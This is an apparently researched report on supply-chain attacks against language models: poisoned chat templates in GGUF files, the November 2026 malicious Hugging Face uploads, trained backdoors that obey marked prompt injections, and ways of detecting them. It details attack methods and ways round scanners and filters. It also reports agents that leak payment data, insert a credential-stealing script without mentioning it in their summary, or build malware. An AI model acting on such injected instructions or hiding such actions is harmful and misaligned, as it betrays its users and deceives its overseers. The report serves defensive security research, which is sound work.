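Pillar Security, which later reported Deadbugz, warned of this attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. When a user asked for a web page, a hidden instruction made the model add a malicious script to the page. The model answered other requests normally.

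Patrick Peng had already shown in 2024 that a template could run malicious code on the computer that loaded the model, because one popular program didn't restrict what templates could do. Running templates in a sandbox solves that problem, but it doesn't stop Pillar's attack, in which the template only adds text, which every template has to do.

Pillar also found that a careful user could check the wrong template. Publishers often offer a model in several GGUF files, compressed to different sizes, and the model's page on Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first file. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and poisoned ones in the rest. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, an application for running models locally, loads the bundled template automatically. Its developers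 answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

Pillar had tested only one model, so Fogel and researchers at Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the phrase.

In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. With 500 questions per condition, average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the trigger phrase appeared. The phrase alone, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Some of the errors would be hard to notice, such as the claim that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor (he wanted him to be a priest). Others were more obvious, such as one model's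 answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

In the second test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. Models did so in 90 per cent of triggered answers when the link was visible and in 81 per cent when it was hidden in a comment that a web page would not display. The rate was 67 per cent when the instruction asked for the link in encoded form, so the paper's headline figure of over 80 per cent applies only to the first two cases. No model produced the link without both the altered template and the trigger. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports a rate above 90 per cent from an earlier version of the study.

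The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models using llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Results differed by less than five percentage points on average, because each engine runs the bundled template before the model receives any input.

Fogel and colleagues conclude that models which follow instructions better are more vulnerable, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Their Llama results fit this conclusion. Under attack, the 1-billion-parameter version still answered 19.2 per cent of the questions correctly, while the 70-billion version answered 0.2 per cent correctly. But newer models sometimes complied less with the attacker's instructions than similar older ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, kept 29.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 9.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The study includes none of the large open-weight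 models released in 2026, so its rates may not apply to them.

### Agents that run a poisoned model

A hidden instruction can do harm through an agent without anyone relying on a wrong answer, because the agent can act on it at once. Fogel and colleagues tested three of the models as agents on two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether an agent given office and banking tasks also does something for an attacker. Agent Security Bench tests whether an agent uses a malicious tool placed among legitimate ones. Attackers in these benchmarks normally hide their instructions in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, but Fogel and colleagues put them in the chat template.

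| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded at most 0.8 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's score on Agent Security Bench overstates the attack's effect, because the model often chose the malicious tool even without a hidden instruction. The paper reports 3,868 episodes in total, but this seems to leave out many runs, since its detailed results for Agent Security Bench alone list almost 7,000.

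In almost half of Qwen3-8B's failed AgentDojo episodes, its reasoning dealt only with the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28 per cent, it ran out of reasoning space before it could act. It rarely refused outright, so its lower scores do not mean that it recognised the attack. The researchers expect that a hidden instruction containing a ready-made tool call would succeed more often, but they did not test this on Qwen.

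They also ran two demonstrations with popular open-source agents. In the first, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, had to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was a pair of labels found on most card payment forms. This goes slightly beyond the formal definition because the words came from the shop's page, not the user. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, addresses and card details to the researchers' server as soon as the form appeared, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials with a task that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

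The second demonstration used OpenHands, a coding agent, with a poisoned copy of the model CodeScout-14B. The agent first built a clean web application. When the developer asked for a version ready for release, in words that matched the trigger, the agent added a script from the attacker's address. It did this in all five trials and never mentioned the script in its summary of the work. When someone opened the application, the script stole login credentials from their browser, including a token that gave access to the developer's code editor.

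An injected instruction thus led to ordinary malicious code, which stole credentials. Fogel and colleagues present the OpenHands case as an attack on a multi-agent system, but they describe one main agent doing the work. The harm spread from that agent to people who opened the application it had built, not to other agents.

### Why input filters miss the added text

Many companies screen what users type, and sometimes what tools return, for prompt injections. The filter runs in the application, or between the application and the inference engine, when the conversation contains only text from the user, the operator and the tools. The engine then runs the template, which adds the hidden instruction too late for the filter to detect it, and passes the finished text to the model. If the trigger is an everyday phrase, the user's message also looks innocent.

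The defences built into the two benchmarks also mostly failed. Spotlighting, which marks external text so that the model treats it as data, made no measurable difference on AgentDojo because the hidden instruction was in the system text, outside the markers. On Agent Security Bench, a warning to ignore extra instructions cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0 to 36.2 per cent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

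A filter could catch the instruction if it read the finished prompt inside the engine. Checks on an agent's actions could also reveal an attack. The shopping agent, for example, had to contact an unfamiliar address to deliver the card details. These checks would not help when the attack only puts a wrong fact in an answer, because the agent takes no unusual action.

### Searching public models for poisoned templates

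GGUF is the most common format for compressed models, accounting for about 89.5 per cent of such distributions on Hugging Face in April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues. They found 3,130 distinct templates among the site's more than 1.8 million GGUF files, so publishers evidently reuse templates often. This makes unusual templates easier to find, but a poisoned template could spread widely if other publishers copied it.

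The software company Splunk made the first large search for poisoned chat templates. *Trust at Inference Time* describes how Hodgkinson collected metadata from the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. A program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the template. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson inspected roughly 50 templates and found nothing malicious. Templates in the files sometimes differed from those on the repository's page, but only in style or structure, or because the publisher intended them for a different inference engine. He called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

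The reduction to 50 may have hidden a malicious change of a few lines. Pillar reported about 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, so Splunk probably grouped many similar templates together.

Malspark, a security project, repeated the search ten months later across all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the scan on 26 November found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. This finding does not contradict Splunk's result, because the attackers uploaded the models only in late November.

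### The two campaigns of November 2026

An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to people who work in security. The trigger was a two-word phrase that begins many questions. When a user's message contained it, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

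The attack relies on an injected instruction, so it can succeed only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Someone who only chats with the model is safe from it. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. It is also unclear how reliably a model with only 1.7 billion parameters would follow the instruction. The smallest model in Fogel and colleagues' study included a visible link only 39 per cent of the time.

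The other account, Mir2k, combined an injected instruction with ordinary malicious code. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the dates:

1. On 22 November, the account created 14 repositories. Twelve stayed empty and had the names of models that people expected to appear soon.
2. By 24 November, it had uploaded two working models with clean templates. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where inference engines never read.
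3. On 26 November, it replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell.
4. If the user copied this line into PowerShell, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

The program steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and can watch through the webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines cryptocurrency. One of the two copies was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners use to recognise a program.

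Mir2k's template had no trigger phrase and acted on every message. The attacker controlled the timing by changing the template later, much as AIR did when it replaced the web page behind its planted skill. Anyone who inspected the templates in the first days would have found nothing wrong.

The headline of Düzgün's report treats downloads as victims, although the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and some of those must have taken place before 26 November, when the files contained the program but no instruction to start it. Nobody has published the number of infected computers.

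Reports differ on whether the models were still available, mainly because the models were checked on different days. Düzgün found all five online on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them and that the download count had reached 2,807. ThreatRoundup's article of 2 December mentions only their status on 27 November. Hugging Face therefore probably disabled them on 27 or 28 November.

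It did not cover copies elsewhere. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama's registry on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Its fingerprint was identical to the malicious file's.

### Models that run code when they load

A poisoned template needs a model to follow its instructions, and in Mir2k's case a person as well, but other malicious models need neither. JFrog disclosed one such case on 24 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes it in detail.

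A new Hugging Face account offered what looked like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Some models come with their own Python code, and a user can give the loading software permission to run it. Anyone who did so for this model ran a program that collected passwords and access keys from the computer and uploaded them to the attacker's repository. The program started before the software had read any weights. Two files in Python's pickle format, which can run commands when opened, contained the same code. The model's chat template also tried to escape its sandbox and run code, but the sandbox in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, blocks the attempt.

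This was ordinary malicious code that stole credentials. The fake model never had to produce a word.

The code first ran on the attacker's own machine, fourteen seconds after that machine had uploaded it, and published the machine's secrets. These showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, was operating there. JFrog is highly confident that the agent built, uploaded and tested the models, but the person directing it remains unidentified. Five hours after the first model, the same account published a second one, which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, most of which were tests or places to store stolen data. JFrog found no sign of any victim other than the attacker.

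| | Part of the model that the attacker used | What must happen after the download | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| timdedid | Template | The model obeys, and the agent may run commands | Injected instruction, followed by an unknown script |
| Mir2k | Template and end of the file | The user runs a command that the model prints | Injected instruction, followed by ordinary malicious code |
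| JFrog's case | Python code and pickle files | The user loads the model with unsafe settings | Ordinary malicious code that steals credentials |

Blocking a model's custom code closes the main attack route in JFrog's case, provided the loading software enforces the block. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository bypass this safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded it.

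### How far the finds support the alarm

Malspark's scan shows that criminals do use poisoned templates, but it found them in only five of 226,310 repositories, or about one in 45,000. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models without their usual safety training. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*), so malicious templates seem to be rare even in this group.

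Criminals use Hugging Face far more for simpler tricks. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web applications) that promoted fake video game cheats. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reports on many fake models that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and says that one of the most popular contained no neural network.

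The five models are a minimum, however, because the scan covered one platform on one day and could not include models already deleted. Scanners that look for suspicious patterns can also miss a disguised template. Fogel and colleagues point out that the attack still works if the attacker encodes the trigger or spreads the rule over several parts of the template.

Both campaigns were also cruder than the attacks in the study. Mir2k's models printed a strange command at the top of every answer, and timdedid's template contained a web address and an instruction to run a script. A template that contains hidden instructions to give wrong answers has none of these signs, and might look much like the custom templates that many organisations write for good reasons. Nobody has reported such a template in real use, but this is weak evidence that none exists.

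The study's high success rates apply only after somebody has installed a poisoned model and used the trigger. They don't measure how often that happens, and the five finds suggest that it is still uncommon. The risk is greatest for people who give agents powerful tools and run them on models from unknown publishers. Pillar notes that tool-calling models often need custom templates, so users of these models have less reason to suspect an unfamiliar template.

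### What Hugging Face's scans check

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for known malware and for pickle files that could run code, and tools from Protect AI and JFrog check for dangerous model formats and program code. A poisoned template passes all of these checks because it is plain text with ordinary template logic. Fogel and colleagues tested this by uploading several poisoned models, and a backdoored version of Phi-4 completed the scan without a warning. When they finished their paper, Hugging Face had not committed to checking what templates instruct models to do.

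The scans did no better in November. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about Mir2k's files while they were online. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models has nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. JFrog's second fake model also triggered no warning, because it contained no pickle files.

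Users can check a template by comparing it with the one the model's maker published. Fogel and colleagues, Pillar and Malspark offer free tools for inspecting templates. Volunteers and companies often change templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, and somebody still has to read the added lines. Users can also keep a reviewed template in a separate file and have the inference engine load it instead of the bundled one.

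Keeping a fixed version of the model would have protected early users from Mir2k's later change, but the hidden program would have remained in their files. Programs are easy to hide in GGUF files because inference engines ignore anything after the weights. The loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects files with extra data. But Safetensors models still have a chat template, stored in a separate file that an attacker can alter just as easily.

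## Models trained to obey marked injections

An attacker who can influence a model's training can put a backdoor in its weights. The weights are billions of numbers, so nobody can read the backdoor there as they could read a rule added to a poisoned chat template. Chen, Li and colleagues combined such a backdoor with prompt injection in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, published in October 2025. They trained models to ignore the user and follow any instruction enclosed by a secret marker, which acts as the trigger. The attacker can choose the instructions long after the training.

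Let x be everything the model reads, s the user's instruction, and s′ an instruction that the attacker has planted in the accompanying data, such as a web page. The poisoned model M should behave as follows:

- M(x) = response to s′, if the marker encloses s′
- M(x) = response to s otherwise

The second line also covers injections without the marker, which the model should ignore. Someone testing the model with ordinary prompt injections could therefore conclude that it is well protected.

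### How poisoned examples teach the rule

Developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, training it on example instructions with good responses. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a small number of examples to this dataset but cannot control the training itself. The attacker might publish a large, mostly clean dataset on Hugging Face, or work as an outside labeller who writes examples for developers.

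Each poisoned example combines two harmless instructions. Suppose the first is to translate a sentence and the second is to name three rivers:

1. The attacker writes the translation instruction, then the marker, the instruction about rivers and the marker again.
2. They repeat the translation instruction at the end.
3. They pair this text with a correct answer about rivers and no translation.

The model learns to follow any marked instruction by training on many examples with different instructions. The repetition in step 2 teaches it to ignore the user's instruction even when that instruction comes last. The repetition also makes the examples look less odd. Some filters remove training text with high perplexity, which means a language model rates the text as improbable. The poisoned examples had lower perplexity on average than the clean ones, so such a filter would have kept them.

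### Why the marker gets past StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign are defences that train a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instructions in the data. Both use training examples that have separate sections for instructions and data, with an injected instruction in the data section. StruQ trains the model to produce the response to the user's instruction.

SecAlign also uses the wrong response, the one that obeys the injection. For each example, it minimises this quantity:

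−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here y₊ is the right response and y₋ the wrong one. The model assigns a response the probability π, and a fixed reference copy assigns it π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and Chen and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1. The quantity falls when the model makes the right response more likely, or the wrong one less likely, than the reference copy does.

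Chen and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of a 100,000-example dataset and fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B on it. They then applied each defence using about 20,000 further examples. In the main test, 500 inputs contained an injected instruction to output a phishing address. An attack succeeded if the address appeared in the response.

| Model | Injection | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
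|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Marked | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 52.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Marked | 100.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 39.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Marked | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

The ordinary injection in the table combines several known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and adding a fake answer to make the user's task look finished. Four simpler injections succeeded at most 0.4 per cent of the time after SecAlign. Three defences that only add warnings or reminders to the prompt had no effect on marked injections.

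The marker probably survives because the injections in the defences' training examples don't contain it. The model learns to ignore those injections, but no example pairs the marker with the right response, so the model's reaction to the marker hardly changes. A developer who knew the marker could add such examples, but only the attacker knows it.

The backdoor also worked for instructions unlike those in the phishing test. When the injected instruction was a simple question, marked injections succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases after either defence. They almost always succeeded when the instruction was to write an advertisement, except that SecAlign halved the rate for Mistral.

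In another test, the system prompt told the model to keep a password secret. Marked injections extracted the password in 59 to 89 per cent of cases after either of the two defences. But the marker made little difference against Mistral after SecAlign, where ordinary injections already worked more than half the time.

A standard test of general knowledge would not expose the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored at most half a percentage point lower than clean ones. But a user might notice a successful attack, because in a test without defences, the poisoned models answered the user's own question in fewer than 1 per cent of cases when a marked injection was present.

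These models are small by current standards, and the researchers poisoned them themselves. The models only produced text, so the tests don't show how reliably an agent would use its tools to carry out a marked instruction. The backdoor may not override a model's other safety training. In a single example, Llama3-8B refused a harmful marked instruction, while Qwen2-7B complied.

### From fixed behaviour to any instruction

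Earlier attackers had to choose the hidden behaviour during training. In Virtual Prompt Injection, which Yan and colleagues published in 2024, the trigger is a topic, such as a particular politician. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the method in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The attacker collects questions about the politician, adds an instruction to describe them negatively, and has a capable model answer. The attacker then removes the instruction and uses the questions and slanted answers as training data. A model trained on this data answers as if the instruction were still there.

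BadAgent, also from 2024, extended backdoors to an agent's actions. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a trigger in either the user's request or something the agent read could cause harmful tool calls. A marked injection also reaches the model through what it reads, but the attacker can write a new instruction for each victim.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a large model took about as many documents as poisoning a small one. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016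 per cent of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to Llama.

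*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for an agent's actions, though the attacker needed more examples. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes a model that behaves normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. The model then does what the user asks but also makes a tool call that uploads the user's credentials. In the main tests, the model's reply never mentioned the upload.

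They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also made the malicious call without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

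| Study | Stage of training | Hidden behaviour | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | Gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Extra tool call | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually about 1,000 examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Obeying marked injections | 100 examples, with StruQ | 500 examples |

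The last row comes from a further test by Chen and colleagues on Qwen2-7B. With 500 poisoned examples, or 0.5 per cent of the dataset, the attack worked about as well as with 2,000. With 100, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time without a defence and 7 per cent with StruQ. So the defence does work against a weakly planted backdoor. The researchers described these amounts as percentages of one dataset, so it isn't clear whether 500 examples would be enough in a much larger one. Souly and colleagues' results suggest they might be.

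### Poisoned models inside skills and voice systems

An attacker can also hide a poisoned model inside another component. *BadSkill* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through skills that come with their own small model. The user's main model can be clean. The skill converts a request into fields, such as file type and output style, and the bundled model scores them. If the score passes a threshold, the skill runs the attacker's code instead of its normal function.

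The trigger is a combination of ordinary-looking field values, and combinations of two or three fields worked best. To make the model respond only to the full combination, the researchers also trained it on near misses, in which all but one of the values matched.

The tests covered eight models with 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Averaged over eight skills, the attack succeeded 97.5 to 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When only 3 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, the success rate was still 91.7 per cent. For the smallest model, heavy typing errors reduced the success rate from 98.9 to 80.7 per cent.

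This attack would do harm through ordinary malicious code, and the poisoned model would control when that code runs. The code has to be in the skill or come from somewhere else, so a reviewer might find it. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the code when it would run, because that rule is in the model's weights. Tie and colleagues used a simulated skill environment and a harmless action that wrote a marker file. They did not test any defences.

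A poisoned speech model can pass an injected instruction to a clean agent. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues trained transcription models to recognise one person's voice and add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of whatever that person said. The instruction appeared in 96.9 per cent of the target's transcripts. When the researchers gave these transcripts to GPT-4o and several Claude models as the user's own messages in a simulated banking environment, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5 per cent of cases.

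### Survival through later training

Souly and colleagues found that further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked backdoors from pre-training through post-training. They pre-trained three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that would download and run the attacker's script, so the harm would come from ordinary malicious code.

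The result depended on the trigger. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. With this path, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant in something the agent read, such as a support ticket or a log. It worked for 10.5 per cent of prompts, also with 32 attempts at each.

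The planted string is closer to Chen and colleagues' marker, so their high success rates may not carry over to backdoors from pre-training. The string also triggered one fixed command, which should be easier to learn than obeying any instruction. In both cases, however, most of the weakening had happened by the end of the first stage of fine-tuning, when the rates were already 92.0 and 13.1 per cent.

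The attack needed a lot of poisoned text to reach these rates. A share of 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still produced the command occasionally when the share was 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens. Larger models were more vulnerable throughout, but none of those tested had more than 4 billion parameters.

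Later training can strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces the attempts that earn the highest reward. Before this stage, they used poisoned examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward questions to the attacker's server, but the models did so at most 0.2 per cent of the time.

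The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean data. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so querying it earned more reward than attempting the question alone. Qwen3-8B did not call the server for 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so on nearly every training question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98 per cent. On new kinds of questions, the rates were roughly 20 and 13 per cent respectively. Each call would show the attacker the full question, including any private data in it.

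The team also made versions meant to call the server only when a certain phrase was present. On new questions with the phrase, the call rate rose from about 1 per cent to 30 per cent for Qwen and reached 73 per cent for Claude. Qwen still made no calls without the phrase, while Claude made them about 7 per cent of the time.

This attack works only if the model has internet access during training and the attacker's poisoned examples resemble the training questions. When the researchers lowered the share of poisoned examples to 2 per cent in the version without a trigger phrase, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor.

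The hidden behaviour must also earn reward, and following marked injections normally wouldn't. If the marker never appears in the training data, reinforcement learning neither rewards nor punishes the model for obeying marked injections. Lai and colleagues' results therefore give no reason to expect clean reinforcement learning to either strengthen or remove a backdoor like Chen and colleagues'.

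Attempts to remove backdoors have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues tried fine-mixing, which replaces some of the poisoned model's weights with those of the clean pre-trained model and then fine-tunes the result on clean data. Phishing attacks on Llama3-8B stopped working, but marked instructions to write an advertisement still succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time. On Qwen2 and Mistral, the advertising attack's success rate remained above 90 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean data removed Krčo and colleagues' speech backdoor. Das and colleagues could suppress backdoors that biased the opinions expressed in a model's output, but the methods either made the model considerably less useful or required a lot of extra computation.

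### Finding the trigger

A trigger can be several tokens long, and a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so nobody can try every phrase. Most methods run the model and look for inputs that cause suspicious behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of the trigger without running the suspect model at all:

1. The auditor subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the suspect model. This leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
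2. For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.
3. The auditor takes the same measurements for about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect's score for each token lies above the clean average.
4. The token with the highest result is the candidate.

Step 3 is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens strongly in any model. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

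The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two small models. An auditor could then test phrases containing that token. But Khilar also built two attacks that defeated the method completely. The more effective one adds the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor worked as well as before. The tests used an artificial task, in which the trigger made the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and the results are not evidence about models much larger than a billion parameters.

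Microsoft announced a scanner that needs no clean models for comparison in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Models sometimes memorise their poisoned training data. According to The Hacker News, the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service.

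The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had up to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models.

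A model that obeys marked injections could be harder to catch, because its output depends on whatever instruction the attacker writes. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), an earlier scanner called BAIT looks for one fixed response that the model completes after seeing only its first token. An attack with no fixed response is a clear problem for that method. Microsoft's scanner might still find the marker if the model had memorised it, but the results above don't cover this case.

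Other methods find something close to the trigger or raise too many false alarms. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases similar to the trigger highest for one Llama-2 model, but none activated the backdoor. In an early test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner identified all three backdoored models but also labelled all five clean ones suspicious. Finding the exact trigger isn't always necessary, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate the backdoors it studied.

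Looking for unusual activity inside a model may not be enough either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with harmless backdoors, acquired in pre-training, that switch the output from English to French or German. The parts of the model that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle French and German. A backdoor could therefore work largely through normal parts of the model, and removing those parts might damage its other abilities. It is unknown whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

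An auditor can also check the model's actions without trying to find the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call, and a language model then compares the most suspicious ones with the user's request. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

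General safety checks did much worse in Lai and colleagues' study. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none of those 13 contained a call to the attacker's server. A language model that reviewed the transcripts flagged 22 responses, only one of which was a real case. The calls looked like normal tool use, so a reviewer would need to know to check where they went.

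### No known case in real use

No public report describes a model in real use that an attacker had trained to obey marked injections. Researchers created all the trained backdoors described above.

Some reports overstate how established such attacks are. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that a backdoor dependent on a hidden trigger "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model that gave false information. Criminals have used simpler methods. The manipulated models described in heise online's *Hugging Face* gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer through ordinary malicious code in pickle files. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026 relied on altered templates or ordinary code.

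Attackers have good reason to prefer poisoned templates and malicious code in model files. Editing a template requires no training, and code in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads it. A marked injection works only if the victim uses the poisoned model and that model later reads the attacker's text. However, a trained backdoor would be much harder to discover, and it would pass Hugging Face's scans just as poisoned templates did, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

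## How a compromise persists and spreads between agents

Deleting a malicious component does not undo what the agent did under its influence. The agent may have edited a file of standing instructions, saved a false fact in its memory or changed its own settings, and later sessions can load any of these changes.

| | Who can write to it | When it takes effect again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
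| Instruction file | The user, the agent, anyone who can change the project, or a program on the computer | At the start of each session in that folder | Deleting the text from every copy, including those in repositories |
| Long-term memory | Usually the agent, based on what it has read and done | When a later task resembles the saved entry | Finding and deleting the entry |
| Stored settings | The user, the agent, or a program on the computer | When the agent software starts, often before the model reads anything | Restoring the settings and replacing any stolen credentials |

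### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Codex, Cursor and several other coding agents read AGENTS.md when they start. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Claude Code checks the current folder and every folder above it, so one file in a parent folder can affect many projects.

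Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a real attack through an AGENTS.md file in a user's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but near the end it included an instruction to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. A coding agent on the customer's computer followed the file and tried to install the package. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, blocked the installation before any code ran.

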